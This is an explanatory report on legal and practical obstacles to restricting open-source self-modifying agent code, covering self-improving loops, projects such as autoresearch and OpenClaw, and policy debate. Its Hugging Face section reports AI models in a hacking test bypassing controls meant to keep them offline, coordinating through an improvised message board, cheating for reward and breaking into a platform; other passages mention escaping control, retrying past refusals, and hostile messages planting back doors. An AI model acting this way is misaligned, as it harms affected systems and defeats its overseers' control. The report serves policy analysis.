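# Legal and practical obstacles to restricting open-source self-modifying agent code

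## Self-modifying agent code and the people who publish it

Self-modifying agent code is software that lets an AI model edit the program it works through. Since 2023, hobbyists, researchers and companies have published such software free online, where anyone can download, alter and run it. Some people who worry about AI systems improving themselves without supervision want the law to restrict this software. The main dispute is whether the law should restrict publishing the code, only running it, or neither.

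A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, a programmer wraps it in ordinary code that sends it instructions, passes its answers to other programs, stores the results and calls the model again. This code is called the scaffold (many programmers say "harness"). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as a model coupled to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training. A scaffold is readable text, sometimes only a few hundred lines long, while weights are stored in huge files that mean nothing to a human reader, so a law written for one may not cover the other.

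### How a self-improving loop works

A self-improving loop is a running process that changes an AI system, measures the result, keeps the better version and repeats. Where the system edits its own scaffold, a round goes like this:

1. The scaffold hands the model a goal and the text of the program in which the model is running.
2. The model reads that code and proposes a change, such as a new way of searching through files.
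3. The scaffold saves the old version and writes the change into the program.
4. The scaffold runs the changed program on a fixed test and records the score.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the new version stays. If not, the scaffold restores the old one.
6. The process returns to step 1 with whichever version survived, until a person, a time limit or an empty account stops it.

The best-known small example is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released in March 2026. Its agent edits the training script of a small language model, not its own scaffold, but the rounds follow the same pattern. The instructions that accompany the code describe three files that matter (Karpathy, 2026). The first prepares the data and does the scoring, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains the small model and its training procedure,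 and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain English in which the human tells the agent how to proceed. Each training run lasts five minutes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night. The score is the average number of bits the small model needs to encode each byte of text it did not see in training, and lower is better.

A human still chooses the metric. OSSInsight's *54,000 Stars in 19 Days* (2026), an analysis of public data about the project, argues that autoresearch turns research into search, in which the agent tries to lower a number but does not decide whether that number is worth lowering. This works when there is a single clear score, a quick test and a safe way to undo a bad change. According to OSSInsight, most real research problems have none of these.

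Even a clear score can mislead. One user quoted by VentureBeat worried that running so many experiments against the same test text would "spoil" it, because the loop would start to favour changes that suit the quirks of that text. Doubts about the test are much older than language models. Ren and colleagues note that the success of EURISKO, an early-1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on a user who read the output and removed the bad rules by hand.

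### What such a system can change

The word "self-modifying" covers four different things. In the mildest case, an agent changes its notes or prompts. It records that its user likes short answers, for example, or rewrites its own standing instructions, and reads the new text next time. An agent may also add to its tools or skills, for instance by writing a small program that fetches a sports score and emails it, then storing that program for reuse. A deeper change is to the scaffold code itself, including the loop, memory handling and the rules about which commands the agent may run. Finally, a system may alter a model's training code or weights, and so change what the model can do even without a scaffold.

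Ren and colleagues mainly distinguish changes to a model's weights from changes to the scaffold around it. Updating the weights is slower, but the gains are more stable and carry across many tasks. Changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse. The listed parts of the scaffold overlap, since a stored skill is already code and a sentence in a notes file can redirect an agent as thoroughly as a new function.

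Most published projects leave the underlying model unchanged because they rent access to it. The scaffold sends text to a company's server and gets text back, and the weights never leave the company. With an open-weight model, however, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machine. A user with enough hardware can also train it further, and no supplier can cut the agent off.

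### Repositories, forks and licences

Much of this software is on GitHub, a platform that hosts code. Each project has a repository, which stores the code and the full history of changes. The maintainer runs the project and decides which changes to include. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests, which the maintainer may accept, rework or ignore.

Anyone can also make a fork, a separate copy that others can develop independently. A GitHub account named ido, for example, holds a fork of autoresearch that still carries Karpathy's instructions and signature. A mirror is a copy at another address that reproduces each change made to the original. GitHub shows how many forks each repository has and how many stars, which are bookmarks. Stars measure attention more than use, and downloading the files adds to neither count.

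Autoresearch, OpenClaw and the current version of BabyAGI use the MIT licence, one of the most permissive open-source licences. Valletta Software's *OpenClaw GitHub Repository* explains to prospective business users that the licence lets anyone read, copy, fork and modify OpenClaw's code, run it on their own hardware and use it commercially, so long as they keep the copyright notice.

### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

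Auto-GPT, the project that first made autonomous agents famous, took a goal from the user and called OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly to plan and carry out the steps, but it did not rewrite itself. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small company called Significant Gravitas, uploaded it on 30 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). Two days later, Richards announced that the program could now write and run its own scripts, which allowed it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve" (post reproduced in The Decoder, *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT*).

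Auto-GPT's code did not support the claim that it could rewrite itself. Its file functions confined it to a single working folder and raised an error if a path led outside, though a later version made the confinement a setting. The feature list in Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* that spring covered web access, memory, file storage and plugins, but did not mention the program editing its own source. iiab.live's *Auto GPT*, a copy of the Wikipedia article from May 2023, states that the program could not modify OpenAI's proprietary models and did not ordinarily have access to its own base code. Auto-GPT wrote new programs rather than rewriting itself. It remains popular under the name AutoGPT. Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026) lists 188,200 stars and 46,800 forks on 27 November 2026, and a custom licence.

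BabyAGI appeared at about the same time and was even simpler. Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle venture capitalist, wrote it in roughly 140 lines of code. VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)* divides the program into a task list, a priority queue and an execution loop. The model generated tasks, put them in order, worked through them and generated more. The original did not act on its answers, as Kahn noted in 2023, but other developers soon built versions that did.

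Nakajima later archived that script and started again from a different idea. According to the README of the later *BabyAGI*, the aim is to build "the simplest thing that can build itself". This version keeps its functions in a database. When it receives a request, it checks whether an existing function will do. If none will, the model breaks the job into small reusable pieces, writes them and stores them for later use. An experimental feature invents tasks that a user such as a salesperson might request, then builds functions to handle them. SourcePulse's *babyagi-2o* describes a sibling project, BabyAGI 2o, that writes and registers new tools during a task. This is self-modification at the level of tools, but not obviously self-improvement, since the README mentions no score that a new function has to beat and says the generated code is minimal and may need work. What's Trending in AI's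 *BabyAGI* lists 22,298 stars and 2,856 forks, counted some time after January 2026.

Autoresearch has the opposite profile. It has a strict test and a loop that runs unattended, but the agent doesn't modify itself. Kahn (2026) points out in *The Karpathy Loop* that it adjusts the training code of a different and much smaller model, so VentureBeat's description of the agent as reading "its own source code" is imprecise. The repository doesn't include the agent. The user downloads about 630 lines of code, starts a commercial coding agent such as Claude or Codex in the folder, and tells it to read the instructions. Running it requires one Nvidia graphics processor.

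Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a somewhat larger model to the standard of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Critics told Karpathy that AutoML, a family of methods companies have used for years to tune models automatically, already did this. He answered that the older methods were far weaker because they had no language model that could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments.

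The speed at which the code spread matters more for the law. OSSInsight counted 54,553 stars and 7,594 forks on 25 March 2026, 19 days after Karpathy created the repository, but only seven contributors to the original. People took the code, ran it with their own instructions and sent nothing back. VentureBeat reported that on the night of 8 March, 35 agents on a peer-to-peer network called Hyperspace ran 333 experiments without supervision and shared their discoveries. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that within a week of the release, Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, had published a plugin with David Cortés that brought the method to another coding agent.

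OpenClaw is the largest of these projects and the hardest to classify. It is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and works with whichever model the user picks. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, made the first commit (a saved change) on 25 November 2025. Willison (2026) reported that the project had 196,000 stars by 15 February 2026. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* gives about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks on 26 August 2026, and Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) lists 394,500 stars and 87,800 forks in mid-November.

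In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger recalls giving the agent knowledge of its own source code and documentation, after which a user who disliked something could ask for a change and "the agent would just modify its own software". He had not really planned this. For a long time, users could install OpenClaw only by copying the repository and building the program locally, so the agent had access to the source.

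*Making OpenClaw Self-Aware*, by a programmer who writes as lispmeister, gives a more cautious account. It says OpenClaw readily changes its skills, settings and memory, but does not rewrite its core code or any model's weights in a dependable closed loop. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenClaw can read and write files and run commands, which lets it patch its source when asked, but it has no built-in routine that tests each patch and keeps the successful ones.

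Most of a self-modification routine would be easy to add to an agent. lispmeister sketches a skill made up of one page of instructions and three short scripts. The agent would use it to find its own source, draft a patch on a separate branch and run the checks, and a person would then approve the result. lispmeister wants that approval to stay manual because a hostile message that the agent reads could otherwise cause it to install a permanent back door. The software does not force users to follow this advice.

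As published, none of these four projects both rewrites its own scaffold and automatically keeps only the versions that score better. Others come closer. OSSInsight points to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system whose coding agents edit their own code. Researchers have measured real gains from it, but it had only 1,944 stars in March 2026, far fewer than OpenClaw. According to *OpenClaw*, a page in an online guide to agent software, Hermes Agent from Nous Research adds a closed-loop self-improvement layer to a design like OpenClaw's.

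### Who publishes, and who runs

The publishers are too varied to resemble an industry. In a notice reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*, Nakajima warns that he "has never held a job as a developer". Karpathy once led AI work at Tesla, and Steinberger had already sold a software company. Many of OpenClaw's contributors are newcomers, and one of its maintainers told GitHub that a good proportion of the first-time pull requests the project accepted came from non-developers with a specific problem to solve. Authorship is also unclear, since Steinberger says that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, built most of OpenClaw.

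The person who publishes agent code is often not the person who runs it. Nakajima was surprised to find other developers running BabyAGI at all. A scaffold on GitHub does nothing until somebody downloads it, connects it to a model, pays for the computing and starts it. The author may not know that this user exists. In 2023, Auto-GPT's calls to GPT-4 went through OpenAI, which charged the user for each one. When a user runs an open-weight model on a home computer, no outside company handles the calls.

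One person writes the code for a self-modifying agent and another posts it. A platform hosts it, strangers fork it, a company may supply the model, and someone runs the program. Restricting the code therefore raises the question of which of these acts a law could forbid, and for whom.

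## The case for restricting publication of the code

An author can delete the code before publishing it, but afterwards other people hold copies, and an order against the author does not bind them. Supporters of restriction therefore want legal restrictions to apply before release. They also argue that a good scaffold greatly increases what a freely downloadable model can do, and that hobbyists run such programs without safety staff or monitoring.

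### Release cannot be undone

The case for restricting publication comes from the debate over open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, warns that these models can let harmful capabilities spread "rapidly and irreversibly", and that users can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, who works on AI safeguards at MIT, counts 7,000 models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed. He adds that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. Once someone else has a copy on their machine, the developer cannot withdraw it.

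Much of this also applies to self-modifying agent code. Unlike weights, the same scaffold file can become more capable when a better model appears, because it works with whichever model the user connects. A regulator who tests the code on the day of release therefore learns little about what it will do two years later. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as easier to reverse than changes to weights, but they mean that the person running an agent can restore an earlier version, which a maintainer cannot do on other people's machines.

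Someone can accept that release is permanent without having to support a ban. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, says that nobody can recall a model after release, but it also rejects a simple choice between open and closed AI. Casper's title describes powerful open-weight models as "wonderful, terrible & inevitable".

### Hobbyists without supervision

The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* criticizes well-known forecasts for focusing on a few companies with some interest in keeping order, when open models reach a much wider range of people. It predicts more experiments like ChaosGPT, a 2023 stunt in which someone gave an Auto-GPT agent the goal of destroying humanity. It also predicts that some operators will deliberately give up control of their agents and others will run them without safeguards.

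*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) asks leading AI developers to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. It also asks them to protect critical AI software from theft if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible. These duties would fall on companies, not hobbyists. But if some software is so dangerous that companies should protect it from theft, it is hard to see why anyone should be free to post its equivalent online.

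*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* reports that most of the leading researchers consulted on keeping control of AI systems were much less concerned about open models than about models inside laboratories, usually because the laboratories have the most powerful ones. Their view holds only if open models stay behind or society is ready by the time they catch up.

### The draft international agreement

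The most far-reaching proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would forbid very large training runs and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the thresholds should exclude most household and personal use.

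Article VIII of the draft would require each country to prevent prohibited research on its territory and would forbid it to "assist, encourage, or share" such research. Forbidden help includes funding, hosting, teaching and publishing. A treaty body would decide which research to prohibit and which only to monitor. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

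Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls threefold each year. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below a single H100 within three years and to the level of an ordinary home computer within five. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They would rather stop people from developing and sharing the dangerous methods. This is probably the best argument for restricting publication, because the alternative may be to monitor what people run at home.

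It isn't clear that the draft would cover a self-modifying scaffold. Its list of restricted research refers to methods for training general-purpose AI, and a scaffold around a fixed model doesn't train anything. The commentary, however, also includes algorithms used in inference (running a finished model). The draft exempts research on specific applications, and the developer of a coding agent could claim that exemption. The ban probably wouldn't cover BabyAGI, but it might cover a system that made agents better at AI research in general, if the treaty body decided that the system materially advanced the world towards superintelligence.

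When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They accept that if models could automate much of AI development, running them would need controls as well as training them. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports a much milder step, an American bill that would make developers disclose details of advanced systems before deployment, and calls for extending it to training and internal use.

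### Experiments with self-modifying scaffolds

Experiments support the claim that scaffolds multiply a model's abilities. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent read logs of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code to produce a child. The system tested the child on coding tasks. Any child that still worked and could edit code entered the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

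After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. The agents had added finer editing tools and begun making several attempts at each task, using a model to choose the best answer. One run took about two weeks and incurred "significant API costs", the fees for access to the model.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment with parts of the method removed. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. This is the most direct evidence that self-modification helped, since agents that got better at coding also got better at improving agents. Keeping the archive also helped. Two of the winning agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, and a system that always built on its latest version had trouble recovering from a bad change.

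The *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiments relied on rented models, but *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its system gives the agent more evidence before each rewrite by letting it compare its attempts at different tasks to find a recurring fault, or study how an agent from another branch of the archive handled a task it had failed. On Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, the model's score rose from 50.8% to 93.3% through scaffold changes alone. The starting score comes from a sample of about 60 tasks and the final score from all 225, but the final agent did equally well on the sample. On a sample of SWE-bench, the gain was smaller, from 68.3% to 78.3%.

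Liu and colleagues then froze the improved scaffold and connected it to a different open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9% on Polyglot. They don't report the model's score with the original scaffold, so we can't tell from this result how much the improved one contributed. Their SWE-bench experiment does include that comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45.0% of the sample with the original scaffold and 75.0% with one developed on Qwen. Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern with a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rose from 19.0% to 59.5% with their evolved agent. These results support the worry that a scaffold published today will strengthen models that come out later.

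A small group could get the hardware it needs. The Polyglot run took about 40 hours on eight H100s, which would cost roughly $250,000 at MIRI's price, but anyone can rent them by the hour. Running the finished agent takes far less hardware. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights, which fill about 70 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one H100. Compressed to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, they fill about 18 gigabytes and fit on a high-end gaming card. Eight H100s are half of what the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities, and the experiment trained no model. The treaty's limits on chips and training would therefore not have prevented the experiment, and only its restrictions on research could have.

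### From coding scores to open-ended improvement

These gains fall far short of an AI system that keeps improving itself without limit, which is the outcome people fear most. Fortune (2026) describes the worry as a "hard takeoff", in which a system rapidly surpasses human abilities and escapes control. In both experiments the model's weights never changed, so the scaffold could only draw more out of abilities the model already had. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, which the agents could not edit. The researchers leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

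Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a bare agent, and their best one roughly matched the best hand-designed open-source agent whose results others had checked. Much of the rise from 20.0% to 50.0% may therefore come from rediscovering good engineering. That would still help a user who lacks the skill to do the engineering, but it doesn't show that the system can outperform human designers.

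A later paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026), found much smaller improvements. The team used separate tasks to guide the search and to produce the final score, and ran each experiment 12 times. Their best method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Polyglot from 57.4% to 65.2%. Across two models and two benchmarks, the method's gains ranged from about 4 to 8 percentage points. Both this team and Liu's also tested an older search method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which gained 27 points on Polyglot with Qwen but fewer than 7 with either model Darzi's team used. The models, starting scaffolds and budgets all differed, so the 42-point jump may not be typical. Overfitting to the sample probably doesn't explain that jump, because the score held up on the full set of tasks.

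Liu and colleagues say their results don't establish that the method would work for agents outside coding or for open-ended software maintenance. Supporters of restriction can still argue that even a one-off improvement in a free model's ability to write software, if large, could help someone write malicious software.

The transfer results are a problem for any ban that covers only self-modifying code. The improved scaffold keeps its advantage after the search ends, even if it never changes again, so a publisher could remove the self-modifying part and release the rest as an ordinary coding agent.

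Both research teams knew about the risks and released their code. They ran their agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, and Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour. Liu and colleagues warn that a bad self-edit can persist in later generations, and they discourage using the evolved agents outside controlled settings. A person who downloads the code can ignore that advice. Jeff Clune, a senior author of *Darwin Gödel Machine*, acknowledges "tremendous risks" from superintelligence in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, but he continues the work.

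### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and did not yet know which model had powered the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

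According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models were taking an internal test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards when some got stuck on very hard tasks and bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They shared discoveries through an improvised message board, then attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

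Supporters of restriction can point out that an OpenAI team noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn of its significance. If a company with security staff can miss such signs for weeks, a hobbyist is likely to do worse. OpenAI could also deactivate and encrypt the research model afterwards, but no one could do that to code and weights on thousands of private machines.

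According to the account, OpenAI also found in later tests that the scaffold and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An agent that can rewrite its own scaffold could weaken these protections, whether or not anyone meant it to.

But the incident involved a laboratory's models and computers, and no hobbyist's code. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals. It doesn't list self-modifying scaffolds among the causes, and a ban on publishing them would not have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release. Senator Bernie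 Sanders referred to the attack when announcing a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, but the bill is aimed at AI companies.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

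## The case for leaving the code free to publish

Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that no supplier could restrict, and had one because somebody had published it. Civil-liberties groups, open-source organisations and many academic researchers want such publication to stay unrestricted. They have mostly written about open-weight models or AI as a means of expression, and seldom about scaffolds, so some of their arguments need adapting.

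In the 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, represented a doctoral student who wanted to publish encryption code despite export controls. EFF still calls the case a landmark for treating code as speech. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, and Mozilla led a comment to the US government in favour of open models. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) quotes the comment's warning that export controls on model weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Rozenshtein, a law professor, rejects this claim for weights because people cannot read them, but distinguishes them from human-readable source code. A scaffold is source code, so publishing it is easier to defend than publishing weights.

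The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues that liability belongs to the person who does wrong, not to the tool. According to FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), fraud is fraud whether someone uses a pen or a keyboard, and where the law has real gaps, new rules should be narrow and aimed at conduct. In 2025 FIRE opposed a Texas bill that would have made developers and distributors of AI systems liable for discrimination, arguing that they would weaken their systems to avoid liability. For agent code, FIRE's principle would mean prosecuting the person who uses an agent to break into a computer, not the publisher. But FIRE's examples mostly involve people who intend the wrong they do. A hobbyist whose unattended agent causes damage may not have committed any intentional offence, and a prosecution afterwards doesn't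 retrieve the code.

### Reading the code

Published code lets other people find faults its author missed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others use to build products. Outside researchers, auditors and journalists can examine an open model closely, and wider scrutiny of earlier digital technologies exposed problems developers had overlooked. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that host or promote open software, including GitHub, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative.

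The argument is even stronger for scaffolds. A programmer can read a few hundred lines in an afternoon and check whether the agent can edit its own test, which folders it can reach and what makes it stop. Because Auto-GPT's source was public, anyone could see in 2023 that it did not rewrite itself, contrary to its author's announcement.

Attackers can read the code too, and one who finds a flaw in a popular scaffold can use it against everyone who runs that scaffold. A fix to the original does not reach a fork until the fork's owner copies it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs only one working flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. They still expect defenders to benefit more from automated tools, since defenders have better access to their own systems. That assumption is fair for a bank with a security team but weak for a hobbyist running an outdated fork.

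Self-modification also limits what inspection can reveal. Readers see the program as its author published it, but a user's copy may have rewritten itself many times since. Inspection still helps with any part that the agent cannot change, such as the scoring file in autoresearch. If the agent can change everything, inspection covers only the starting point. Publication also does not guarantee that anyone will look for faults, as Kapoor and colleagues say of open models. Autoresearch, for example, attracted a great many stars but very few contributors.

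### Repeating the experiments

Researchers need to rerun one another's experiments. According to Kapoor and colleagues, companies have made this harder by regularly retiring closed models that earlier studies used. Safeguards can also block legitimate work, such as simulations of online behavior that have to include abusive messages. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts it as a benefit of open models that providers can't change or withdraw them. Some of the institute's own safety research requires access to weights. Weights are often not enough, though. Tracing a model's bias to its source, for example, also requires the training data.

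The scaffold is a large part of an experiment on self-improving agents. The modest gains that Darzi and colleagues measured show why other teams need to try such methods themselves. If the law stopped researchers from publishing their code, governments would have to judge the danger of self-improvement largely from what AI companies told them.

Supporters of restriction can answer that science only needs several competent teams to have the code. A government could let approved laboratories exchange it under supervision. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer can vary who gets access, for what purpose and when. This is a good answer to the argument from reproducibility, but supervised exchange would exclude people like Nakajima, who wrote BabyAGI without ever having worked as a developer. It is also less suited to inspection, which benefits from many readers with different skills.

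### Who would keep the capability

A ban on publication would not stop a large company from running self-improving loops on its own computers, and it could leave the company with better agents than anyone outside could study or build. R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* draws on 2024 testimony to Congress and concludes that the central question is whether "a small number of regulators, incumbent firms, and political actors" should decide what people may ask. It argues for competing models that criticise one another.

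Kapoor and colleagues also make an economic argument for open models. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do, while users of an open model can change its behaviour. If many products depend on one model, they may also share its faults, much as flaws in Intel and ARM-based processors exposed a vast number of computers at once. But open models don't make the chip market less concentrated, and training a model is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for the Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices.

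Writing a scaffold costs very little compared with training a model, so hobbyists can compete at it. But if they rent the model, its owner can raise the price or cut off access. Freely published agent code therefore spreads power mainly when people can also get open weights.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, extends the argument to countries. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin expects an American ban to leave the world market to them and make the risks worse. Hedlin accepts that open weights carry special risks, but wants the US government to spend tens of billions of dollars on safer American open models instead of banning open weights.

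Those who favour restriction may accept some concentration for the sake of safety, since inspectors can watch a few companies more easily than a million users. They can also point out that the argument applies only to a ban on publication alone. A national law aimed only at public repositories might give companies a monopoly on the prohibited methods, but MIRI's draft treaty would not, because it would also restrict research inside companies.

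### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Kapoor and colleagues define it for the deliberate misuse of open models, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps, which can also be applied to a small scaffold that edits its own code and keeps the versions that score best:

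1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Suppose a small criminal group connects the scaffold to an open-weight model and uses the loop to build a better agent for finding security flaws.
2. Establish the risk that exists without the release. Attackers already have fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until it fails, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing attacks. They can also download ordinary coding agents.
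3. List the existing defences. These include layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, software updates and laws against computer intrusion. Monitoring by a model supplier doesn't help here, because the group runs the model itself.
4. Estimate the added risk by comparing the group's abilities with the scaffold and with the next best tool. The best agent from *Darwin Gödel Machine* only roughly matched the best hand-designed open-source agent, so a skilled group might gain little. An unskilled group might gain more, especially if the publisher released the improved agent as well as the loop that produced it.
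5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. A software company can run the same loop to find flaws in its own code before criminals do. A small organisation that installs updates late would benefit less.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate holds only for current models, because a better model could make the same scaffold more dangerous without anyone changing a line.

On this view, the bare loop adds little to what a capable attacker already has, because a good coding agent can write a similar one on request. The case for restriction is stronger for a highly tuned scaffold that took weeks of computing to produce, even if it no longer modifies itself.

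The framework doesn't always favour publication. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models pose a low marginal risk in automated searches for security flaws, but a considerable one in fake sexual images of real people. Users can tune open image models to depict a particular person, and many of the models run on a phone or laptop. They also found the risk analysis incomplete in six of seven earlier studies of misuse. Those six studies could not establish an increased risk by themselves, though this did not make them wrong.

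Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers. They also set aside scenarios in which AI takes over. That is a serious omission for self-modifying code, because many supporters of restriction worry less about criminals than about a loop that escapes its operator's control. An analyst could add accidents to the framework's first step, but would have few past cases for estimating their likelihood.

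The reassuring result on security flaws also came from much weaker models. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for flaws. They assumed that defenders would still have better access than attackers to the best tools, and that improved models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

AISI's tests in July 2026 make those assumptions harder to rely on. The leading open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, at an estimated $46 a run compared with roughly $85, though neither faced active defenders. Another open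 model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again. The Decoder reports that in a later British and American test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without refusing, but remained far behind the leading American models.

AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, so it thinks its results slightly understate their abilities. A self-improving scaffold tunes itself to get more out of a model, so the tests don't show how much a published scaffold would add to an attack.

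Stronger models raise the total risk, but not necessarily the marginal risk of publishing one more scaffold. As models get better at programming, they can write their own scaffolds, so a published one saves the user less work. Supporters of restriction can reply that by this reasoning every release would be acceptable, because each adds little to what is already available, even as the total risk keeps growing. The disagreement is partly about whether a law should be based on the risk from a single release or from the whole supply of tools.

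### Federal policy since 2024

The US government adopted the marginal-risk approach in a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. President Biden's executive order on AI had required the report. NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". The 30 July summary limited that advice to currently available systems (NTIA, 2024).

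Public Knowledge, a public-interest group, summarised the 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) as finding too little evidence to justify restrictions. But NTIA admitted that the report gave little insight into future models and that evidence for restricting them might emerge only after dangerous models existed. The report therefore offers limited support for leaving today's models unrestricted.

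President Trump rescinded Biden's order, but his administration was at least as favourable to openness. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, called open models "essential for academic research" and left the choice between open and closed release to the developer. It also proposed better access to computing for researchers and start-ups. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* notes that the plan assigned NTIA to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models.

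Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this arrangement authorises compulsory licensing for publishing or releasing AI models. Congress could still require a licence, and the wording refers to models, not scaffolds. Another section tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is close to FIRE's preference for punishing conduct.

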